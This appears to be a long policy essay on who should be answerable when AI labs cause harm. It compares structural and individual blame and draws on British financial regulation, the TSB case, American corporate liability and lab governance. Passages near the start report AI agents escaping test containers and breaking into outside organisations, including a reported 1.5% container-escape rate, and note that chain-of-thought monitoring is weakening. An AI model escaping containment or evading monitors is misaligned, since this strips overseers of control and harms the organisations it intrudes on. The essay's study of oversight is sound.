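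The arithmetic behind his comparison depends on safeguards failing for unrelated reasons. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together only once in a million. One mechanic's bad night doesn't make the pilot tired, but a model that can break out of one container may be able to break out of the next for the same reason. The chance that everything fails could then be much closer to one in 100. Labs have to plan for such attempts. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its container in 1.5% of test runs.

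Robinson told NPR that once a model is better at escaping than people are at containing it, people must rely on it wanting to do the right thing, and he considers that an unsolved scientific problem. Loss of control worries him most, though he thinks it is still some way off.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected replies to the essay from several people who know OpenAI well. Joshua Achiam, who works at the company, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices that were adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to popularise the phrase "iterative deployment". He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects that they release products with flaws they already know about, which speeds up the release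 without helping them learn any faster. An OpenAI employee known as roon told him he had nothing to regret, because the approach had been a great success and, if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people found out.

Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI's culture is broken but thinks even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for AI far more capable than people. Robinson sees the need for experienced safety engineers as new, but Mowshowitz disagrees, since ordinary faults have limited AI's usefulness for years. He says Anthropic works hard on its safety culture, with visible results among its technical staff, though he finds even its appreciation of the problem "woefully insufficient". If two labs in the same race can have different cultures, competition does not fully determine how carefully each works.

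The complaint about OpenAI is also older than Robinson's essay. Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment, made a similar criticism of its safety culture when he resigned in 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That two people in different posts found the same fault two years apart suggests that it outlasts individual employees. Sam Altman was chief executive both times, however, so it may not outlast a change of leadership. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of outlook, but found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

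OpenAI replied by pointing to its outside evaluators, its real-time monitoring and its pauses in training.

### Blaming the economic system

The media sociologist Nick Couldry thinks the problem lies in the economic system, not just in any company's habits. "The disease is capitalism", he writes in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He expects that whenever companies develop extremely powerful computing almost entirely for profit, national economic advantage and abstract efficiency, their work will conflict with the broad aims of human life, including survival.

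Couldry's evidence is a September post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki warned that the company was becoming less able to check its models by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Couldry thinks this would be grounds to stop in any reasonable world. Pachocki proposed only to pace the development of models that improve themselves, because such development "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry considers it a symptom of the system Pachocki works in that he can describe the danger so clearly and still give that reason.

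Commercial pressure also affects decisions that have little to do with who has the most capable model, and labs would still need revenue if they agreed to stop racing on capability. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users.

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) makes a milder version of the structural argument. It treats muddled facts and missing context as faults of the technology, which the big developers have reduced by making fixes a priority. The essay attributes many of AI's other problems to political and economic systems that earlier generations built without automated thinking in mind.

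A claim this broad is hard to test because nobody has built comparable AI outside the present economy. Chernobyl is a difficult case for anyone who blames profit alone, since a state with no shareholders built and ran the reactor. Couldry could answer that Soviet planners served economic ends too. But if "economic ends" covers both systems, abolishing private ownership would not solve the problem, and the argument is a less useful guide to what would.

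### Who is responsible for a structure

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her work. The landlords, agents and employers she deals with may all be acting lawfully and even kindly. She still faces homelessness because thousands of people are pursuing their own aims in ordinary ways.

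Young argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, doesn't fit such a case. Under that model, those who caused a past wrong are responsible for it and everyone else is cleared. She keeps it for cases where someone did commit a wrong, but for unjust structures she adds a responsibility shared by everyone whose actions help to sustain them. People can meet this responsibility only by joining with others to change the structure. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise. By this standard a chief executive should do more than a new engineer, but an engineer with scarce skills and many like-minded colleagues across the industry has some responsibility too.

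Young did not want to blame people for failing to meet this forward-looking duty, though she thought others could criticise them. Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to the book that if someone has a duty to act this year and does nothing, by next year that is a past failure, and it is hard to see why they should escape blame for it. Her objection matters for AI labs because their leaders have been describing a dangerous race for years.

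Another answer is that the company itself is responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose voting paradox showed how a committee can approve what its members oppose, argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group deserves to be held responsible if it meets three conditions. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge its options, and have enough control to act on that judgement. An AI lab with a written safety policy, expert advisers and a board plausibly meets all three.

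One of their examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light. An official inquiry found that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. But English courts could then convict a company of manslaughter only if a senior individual was personally guilty, and the prosecution of the ferry company collapsed.

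List and Pettit conclude that if nobody can blame the company in such a case, some of the responsibility falls on no one, and people have an incentive to organise themselves so that this happens. Holding the company responsible gives its members a reason to repair its procedures. The members may still deserve blame for how they set up those procedures or carried out the company's decisions. A manager who refused the warning light is an obvious example.

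### When structure becomes an excuse

The main objection to the structural argument is that people create the structures. Anthropic's leaders rewrote its promise to pause, and OpenAI's chief executive approves changes to the policy that constrains him. AI companies also pay to influence the law. Guirado complains that they pour money into super PACs (American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) to support friendly candidates and block state regulation.

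A lab trapped in the race should welcome a limit that binds everyone. In the payoff table, slowing down alone lowers a lab's payoff by 22, but a law that slowed both labs would raise each one's payoff from 40 to 50. A defender could reply that lobbying is just another move in the race, and that a lab would suffer if it left lobbying to its rivals. That would not explain why a lab would lobby against a law that leaves it better off. A lab that fights the limit needs some other defence, perhaps that the law is badly drafted or would not reach competitors abroad. If it has none, it most likely opposes the limit because it expects to win the race.

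Individuals can also change course before the structure does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a second $25 million donation to an AI super PAC, according to a New York Times headline listed in Shapira's show notes for *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Whatever his reasons, competition between labs had not forced either decision.

### What safety engineers say about blame

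Safety engineers argue for looking beyond individuals on practical grounds, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units found higher recorded rates of medication error in the better-led units, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a low count of reported errors isn't proof of safety. American aviation applies the same idea. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

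The lesson applies to labs because outsiders learn much of what they know about escaped agents from the companies. An engineer who left an internet connection open is often the first to know, and if she expects to be dismissed, she has a strong reason to close it quietly. The three dismissals at OpenAI were for policy violations involving sensitive information, according to Mint, and may have been justified. Even so, colleagues who discovered something worrying might hesitate to share it unless the company made clear which conduct it was punishing.

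However, safety engineers limit this protection. In what they call a just culture, an organization protects people who make honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. NASA's scheme excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. So an OpenAI employee who misconfigured a test might deserve protection, while a manager who read the warnings in May, understood them and approved the July test anyway might not.

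In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends a substitution test to help judge whether an individual is to blame. The test is whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual will probably achieve little. The test can mislead where an entire team has grown careless, because a colleague from that team would make the same error. Sidney Dekker, another writer on accidents, points out that someone also has to decide which conduct was reckless. In a lab, that person is likely to be a manager, whose own decisions may have contributed to the accident.

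### Changing the people, then the rules

Reason's question covers only half of what the dispute about labs requires. An investigator should ask whether different people under the same rules would have prevented the outcome, and whether the same people under different rules would have. The moral reading is right about a case if only the change of people would have prevented the outcome, the structural reading is right if only the change of rules would have, and both are right if either change would have been enough. These questions can't be tested directly, but the two main cases offer some rough comparisons.

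| Case | Different people, similar rules | Same people, different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Pentagon contract | Anthropic refused similar terms; five other companies accepted them | Google gave up a military contract in 2018 under the same chief executive |
| Agents that escaped from tests | Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations | OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia about one breach, but told New South Wales about a later one within 48 hours |

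Five of the six other companies behaved as Google did on the contract, which favours the structural reading. Anthropic's refusal counts against it, but as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts, the government barred the company from federal contracts as a result, and OpenAI quickly stepped in. The answer also depends on which outcome is at issue. Replacing Sundar Pichai might well have kept Google out of the deal, but the Pentagon would still have had AI.

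Pichai was already running Google in 2018, but he made a different decision then, when staff had more leverage. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2026 the government was pushing much harder and Google had dropped its own exclusion of weapons. Turner, who emphasizes individuals, told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that people known inside Google for caring about ethics "largely didn't act". This is consistent with the comparison, since constraints made the right decision easier in 2018 but some people still had the power to press for it in 2026.

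The structural reading is stronger for the agent incidents. Separate staffs at two labs had similar accidents, so carelessness at OpenAI alone cannot be the whole explanation. The faster notice to New South Wales suggests that the same company can behave differently once others expect it to, although by then it was also under far more scrutiny. None of this excuses whoever ignored the earlier warnings. Different people might have connected those warnings and postponed the July test, but the same people might also have done so if a rule had required them to stop after the first escape.

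The founding of the labs offers a longer-running comparison. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who is Demis Hassabis's biographer, observes that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety, that OpenAI's founders meant to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's meant to be safer than OpenAI. Each time, new people with good intentions entered the same competition and ended up racing. This supports the structural claim less strongly than it first appears, because the sample includes only people who wanted to build the technology and leaves out anyone who was content not to, and because Mallaby himself attributes the pattern to a human readiness to accept technological risk.

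Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* doubts that it matters much for policy whether the research is inherently dangerous or the teams are merely sloppy, since the public needs protection either way. It is right that outside rules are needed, but a regulator who blamed only sloppiness might be satisfied with new managers and better checklists, which would leave the labs more careful but still racing each other.

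The moral and structural readings contradict each other only in their extreme forms, which hold that better people would have been enough or that the structure left nobody a choice. Otherwise, a leader can be caught in a race she did not start and still be to blame for opposing the rules that would end it.

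## Proposals to make named people answerable

A company or a legislature can decide in advance who will have to answer if something goes wrong. Investigators then have less to reconstruct after an accident, and that person knows, while she can still prevent it, that she will be questioned.

### One owner for every decision

Martin Sustrik, a software engineer, wrote a post called *Accountability Sinks* about formal processes that replace human judgement. One proposal in the LessWrong discussion that followed was to give every decision and rule in an organisation exactly one owner. Sharing a task among three people invites diffusion of responsibility, and even if they vote, someone has to decide when to stop arguing. The owner can consult any number of advisers, but she makes the decision, and her superior reviews a record of it.

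The owner of a rule is someone who thinks it is a good rule and can suspend or change it. Being listed as the owner on an organisation chart is not enough. Staff can record an exception when the rule produces an absurd result, and if exceptions pile up, the owner hears about them and rewrites the rule.

Supporters of single ownership would leave power with one person and review each use of it, because power becomes hard to see when many bodies share it. People who distrust a decision-maker often add committees and approvals instead. OpenAI's release decisions already have one formal owner, but outsiders cannot tell who owns many of the smaller decisions that lead up to a release.

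One participant claimed that the squirrels at Schiphol would have survived if a single Dutch official had been required to order their destruction and take full responsibility for it. This is plausible, since having to sign an order gives a person a reason to hesitate. But it is overstated, since officials have signed far worse orders in their own names.

Sustrik's team at Google answered for whether Gmail worked, but nobody prescribed how its members should deal with an outage. That arrangement suits a service whose failures show up within minutes. A lab's safety lead may wait years to learn whether she judged a risk correctly, and even then a good outcome could be luck. Whoever holds her accountable would have to judge her by the precautions she took, which is roughly what British financial law does.

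### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Few senior British bankers faced personal consequences for the financial crisis of 2007–2009. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, committees and multiple reporting lines had made it hard for regulators to find out who was responsible for a breach. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that executives had claimed ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions. It wrote that a buck that does not stop with an individual "stops nowhere" (quoted in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2020).

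The regime began in banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business she answers for. The firm also draws a map of how these responsibilities fit together. It must make somebody responsible for certain areas, including its culture, its treatment of whistleblowers and its use of outside contractors. Regulators must approve senior managers before they start.

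A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that her part of the business follows the rules. She does not break this duty merely because something goes wrong. Parliament planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably but dropped the idea before it took effect, so the regulator must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. If OpenAI had worked under such a regime, a regulator would have known before the July 2026 test which executive was responsible for it.

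### The TSB migration

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell then bought TSB and wanted to move it to a version of its own system. TSB decided to make the move in December 2015. It hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, to build and run the new system, and SABIS relied on other suppliers.

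Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had previously run SABIS's Spanish company. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), his Statement of Responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank's services.

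TSB first planned to switch systems in November 2017. Abarca played a key part in postponing the move, but the bank publicly announced a new date in early 2018 almost a month before it had finished the new plan. Work soon fell behind again, and TSB did not follow some of its own testing principles. It had already moved a few services to the new system, and each move had caused problems. Abarca still did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope.

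On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the system was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and several suppliers had qualified their own assurances. The regulator later described these confirmations as partly statements of good intention rather than fact. In the memo recommending that TSB go ahead, Abarca wrote one paragraph saying that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied TSB could rely on its letter. He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers.

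TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

In December 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, fined TSB £48.65 million, according to Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration*. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

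The PRA fined Abarca the following April, almost five years after the migration. It based the penalty on the £777,356.86 he had earned in the tax year before the breach ended:

- 15% of his income, for the seriousness of the breach, came to £116,600.
- A 30% discount for settling early reduced this to £81,620.

The bank's fine was almost 600 times larger. For Abarca, the penalty came to about five and a half weeks' gross pay.

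The PRA found that he had relied on SABIS's letter without checking its basis, and that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his post. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. Thompson wanted investigators to make this kind of finding. A lab's head of testing would be in much the same position if they certified that a contractor's environment was secure because the contractor had written to say so.

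### Whether the regime changed conduct

In its 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reported that about 95% of the firms and 94% of the senior managers it surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the sample covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 or so firms concerned. A more basic weakness is that managers were describing their own conduct to their own regulator. Pay data are harder to embellish, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made firms cut executives' pay more often, or by more, after failures.

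UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. It concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk but found less sign of change among other staff, according to Mondaq.

Independent researchers have found more mixed results. Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had helped implement the regime or were subject to it. The interviewees appeared to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about the regime's effect on culture. They also thought firms had worked very hard on the regime in 2016 and that the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere.

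Regulators have punished few people. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, so the rules can reach the top of a bank. By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, but Abarca's fine a year later was still unusual. Fines may be rare because managers have become more careful, or because regulators seldom pursue them. None of these studies compared the firms with similar ones outside the regime. They support the claim that it is now easier to find out who was responsible for what, but they are much weaker evidence that banks have fewer failures.

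In April 2026, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced that ministers and regulators wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden. They plan to remove from statute the requirement to certify lower-ranking staff every year, which has required some firms to make thousands of individual assessments. Regulators would no longer have to approve every senior manager in advance. They would also set their own requirements for Statements of Responsibilities, replacing the detailed ones in law.

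Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation supported these changes, but many of them were firms that would save money. A minority warned that if the law no longer specified the statements, inconsistent practices within firms could dilute responsibilities. The government still intends to keep senior managers individually accountable. A legislature that wanted to copy the regime for AI labs could start with a few senior posts and leave out the annual certificates for everyone else.

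### A signature and a warehouse

American law has two older ways of holding individuals responsible for a company's conduct. One is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls meant to bring problems to their attention. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

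The certificate makes it harder for an officer to claim ignorance, because he has vouched for the system that was supposed to inform him. But a prosecutor must still prove what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

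The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further because it does not require proof that the officer knew of the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore, and he assigned the matter to subordinates he trusted, but inspectors found rodents there again in March 1972. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $250.

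The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* in 1975. Under its ruling, an executive is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and he did not. The prosecution need not show that he knew about the violation or took part in it, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. After eggs from their company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack and Peter DeCoster pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison, a heavier penalty than Park's.

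The three approaches would have different effects if lawmakers applied them to a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

| Approach | Whom it could reach | What a forum would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable steps, as in Britain | The executive whose statement covered testing | She neglected a reasonable precaution, such as asking whether models had tried to escape before |
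| Certificate, as under Sarbanes-Oxley | The officer who signed that the containment was adequate | He knew that it was not |
| Responsible officer, as in *Park* | Whoever had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the breach | That person had the authority and failed to use it |

If the employees who saw the warnings in May had no power over the July test, and the executive who had that power never heard of the warnings, nobody would be guilty of signing a false certificate. The executive would still be guilty under the *Park* approach, and under the British one if she should have asked. The *Park* approach spares investigators the hard work of proving who knew what, but it may punish somebody who did nothing blameworthy, which is easier to defend when the penalty is a small fine than when it is a prison sentence.

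### Named safety officers and the law on AI

Some labs already have a senior person in charge of safety. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions that depended on assessments of a model's abilities and safeguards, reviewing major contracts, and notifying the board of serious breaches of the policy. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether the company could proceed. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had the standing to stop a release, but he also helped lead the research he was supposed to check.

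OpenAI's head of preparedness runs its work on safeguards and on testing for severe risks, but the chief executive makes the final decision on a release. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, important cases go to internal councils, so outsiders know which body will consider a case but not which person will answer for the decision.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks companies to divide responsibility for severe risks into four jobs: overseeing how the company manages the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee and ownership to executives who run research or product development. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the work and must not also run research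 or product development. Under this arrangement, Kaplan could own the risks but could not also monitor how the company handles them.

The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, since an executive without a budget could do little to reduce a risk. But the code does not require a company to tell the public who holds each job, and the company pays any fines under the EU's AI Act.

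American frontier AI laws are less specific about which people are responsible. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe their internal governance. It doesn't require them to name a responsible executive, and its civil penalties apply to the developer. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came closer to Sarbanes-Oxley. It would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

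The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated a text closer to California's law. The negotiated version takes effect in January 2027, and its penalties also apply to the developer.

Britain has a narrower rule for online platforms. Under its Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer to a request for information. The manager commits an offence if the company withholds or falsifies that information and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule would help with the dispute between OpenAI and California over the state's subpoena, because a named executive would have to be able to defend the company's answers. It would also be fairly easy to adopt, because people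 can agree that a company must not hide its records even if they disagree about how safe a model should be.

### Personal liability for AI executives

One reason to pursue directors and officers personally is that large companies can generally absorb fines as a small cost of doing business (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Giorgos Tsetis applied this argument to AI in Fortune in October 2026. He co-founded Nutrafol, a hair growth supplement company, and invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

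Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, recalls that being legally responsible for any harm his supplements caused kept him awake at night. He thinks the worry was useful because it made him look for dangers that weren't on his company's testing checklist and ensure that problems reached him early. AI executives, by contrast, can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else.

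He would hold executives personally liable only if they release a system they know to be seriously risky, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis's evidence is mainly his own experience as a founder. He has invested in two of the labs and could lose money if liability slowed them down, so his proposal does not obviously serve his interests. However, he also expects it to build the trust that AI companies need. He exaggerates when he writes that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable in law, since Florida had already sued Sam Altman by name.

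The rule Tsetis worked under in the supplement business was probably stricter than the one he proposes for AI executives. Supplements fall under the same federal statute as the food in Park's warehouse, so an executive can be guilty without knowing of the violation. His first condition for AI executives depends on what they know. An executive could therefore protect herself by discouraging staff from bringing her bad news, which is the opposite of what Tsetis wants. A duty to take reasonable steps would remove that advantage, because it also covers what she failed to find out.

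Lawmakers would also have to choose a penalty that matters to very rich people. When the PRA fines a manager, it ordinarily starts from the manager's income. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 put Altman's pay at $76,001, so a fine of 15% would be about $11,400. A ban from senior posts in the industry would probably worry an AI executive more. If lawmakers did choose fines, they would have to stop companies from reimbursing executives, as British financial regulators already do.

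### Moral crumple zones

A company can also comply with a rule that someone must be answerable by naming someone who has little control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an accident with an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

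In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the back-up driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have braked, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But other people at Uber had made a lapse of attention far more dangerous by disabling the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving and by reducing the crew from two operators to one.

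Naming an owner can deliberately make someone answerable for decisions they don't control. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts whose organisers recommended naming an accountable human for every decision. It contrasts this advice with a study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, who interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Some of the systems made the important decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and left the worker to explain it to the customer. One worker complained that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". Because the researchers chose contrasting cases and interviewed only workers, the study cannot show how common this is, but it does show that an employee can be answerable for a decision she can neither change nor fully explain.

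An AI lab could easily produce the same arrangement. Suppose an alarm indicates that agents in a test have reached the internet. The engineer on duty is the named owner of the test's security, but only two managers can stop the run, and neither answers the phone. After the agents break into another company's systems, the lab can point to her name on the form. A commenter on *Accountability Sinks* described the general pattern, in which the person held responsible has no power over the outcome and shields a third party.

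The remedy is to require that whoever answers for a decision has the authority to stop it. The engineer could be responsible for the test's security if she could end the run herself. If she can't, the manager who can is responsible, and also answers for being unreachable. *Park* contains a version of this requirement, since an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

Abarca met the condition. He had helped to postpone the migration once, and he could have withheld the paragraph he signed assuring TSB that SABIS was ready. OpenAI's chief executive meets the condition for releases, but the members of its Safety Advisory Group don't because they cannot block a release. It would therefore be fair to hold them answerable only for the quality of their advice.

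Formal authority may not be enough, because an officer may never dare to stop a launch her boss wants if that boss sets her pay and can dismiss her. Outsiders should therefore ask whether anyone in her post has ever stopped something important, and whether that person kept the job. The officer also needs time to act. Where agents move too fast for that, whoever decided to start the test should be named as the person answerable.

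### Defensive managers and reluctant recruits

Even a person with real authority may respond to liability by protecting herself. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports that some interviewees saw managers turn to lawyers and avoid risk for fear of personal liability. Excessive caution at a bank can hurt customers who need a loan. At an AI lab, supporters of liability want more hesitation before a release, though delay also does harm if the model would have helped doctors or scientists.

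A more serious problem is caution that produces only paperwork. A frightened manager can collect signed assurances from everyone below her, who have collected their own in turn. TSB's suppliers reassured SABIS, SABIS reassured Abarca, and Abarca reassured the board, but the system still failed. The PRA's decision discourages this habit by treating those assurances as insufficient. A regulator for AI would have to be equally willing to examine the evidence behind assurances, and would need staff who could tell a sound test of a model from a bad one.

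Safety engineers warn that fear can also stop people from reporting mistakes. In 1991 Robin Wascher, an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she thought had happened, and nobody punished her. *From Comments on Accountability Sinks*, Sustrik's follow-up to his post, lists the investigation's findings: her ground radar display was out of service, lights on a new terminal blocked her view, and no alarm covered planes on the ground.

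Wascher had no power over the radar or the lights, and the officials who did were better placed to prevent the next crash. For a lab, this suggests placing personal liability on the few people who control how a test is set up and whether it goes ahead, and applying just-culture rules to other staff.

Liability might also drive good candidates away. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers avoided senior posts or played down their importance when the British regime began. Hickman and Brener were later surprised to find a general perception that the regime had little effect on recruitment, and their interviewees did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money". In 2026, however, several firms told HM Treasury that the regime deterred international candidates, particularly Americans. These firms had a reason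 to stress the problem because they were asking for lighter rules, but they also had direct knowledge of their own failed hires.

AI labs recruit from a smaller pool, and many of the people in it could work in another country, but labs also pay enough to compensate for considerable risk. Who turns the job down may matter more than how many do. A careful candidate who expects the chief executive to overrule her will not want to answer for the results, while a candidate who thinks nothing can go wrong will see no risk in accepting. Making safety staff liable without giving them authority would then fill those posts with optimists, much as selective hiring can fill a lab with people who underestimate the danger. The careful candidate has more reason to accept if the contract lets her stop a launch.

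## Proposals for boards, staff, auditors and regulators as checks

Naming the executive responsible for a test helps only if somebody will question her about it. Bovens called that somebody a forum. A forum works best if it is outside the chain of people who made the decision. Directors, trustees, auditors, regulators and even the lab's own staff could serve as one. How good a check they are depends on what they can see, what they can stop and who can remove them. A board that can halt a release is a weak check if the people whose release it halts can replace the board, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

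### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's business was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting about their reasons. Altman had allegedly misled one director into believing that Tasha McCauley wanted another director, Helen Toner, removed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

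The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. The staff had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Employees reportedly had no way to give the investigators information in confidence.

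Nobody had a formal right to overrule the directors, but the staff could leave en masse, which would have left the board with very little to control. The directors weakened their position further by explaining so little, since they were asking people to risk a great deal of money for reasons those people could not judge. A board with documented safety reasons for opposing a particular release might do better.

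OpenAI's present board has more explicit powers. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Under the terms that California and Delaware obtained in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. This power goes beyond what the Preparedness Framework describes, but the overlap between the two boards weakens it. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board, and a director who has just approved a launch in one role is unlikely to stop it in the other. Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee helps, because he knows the technical risks and has no vote on the corporation's board.

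The two attorneys general can enforce these terms, so part of the check is now outside the company, where staff and investors can't vote to remove it. The attorneys general could still agree to loosen the terms. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

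### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who serve as a check on the company. They have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and are insulated from any financial interest in the business. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove directors. In the original design, they would choose one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

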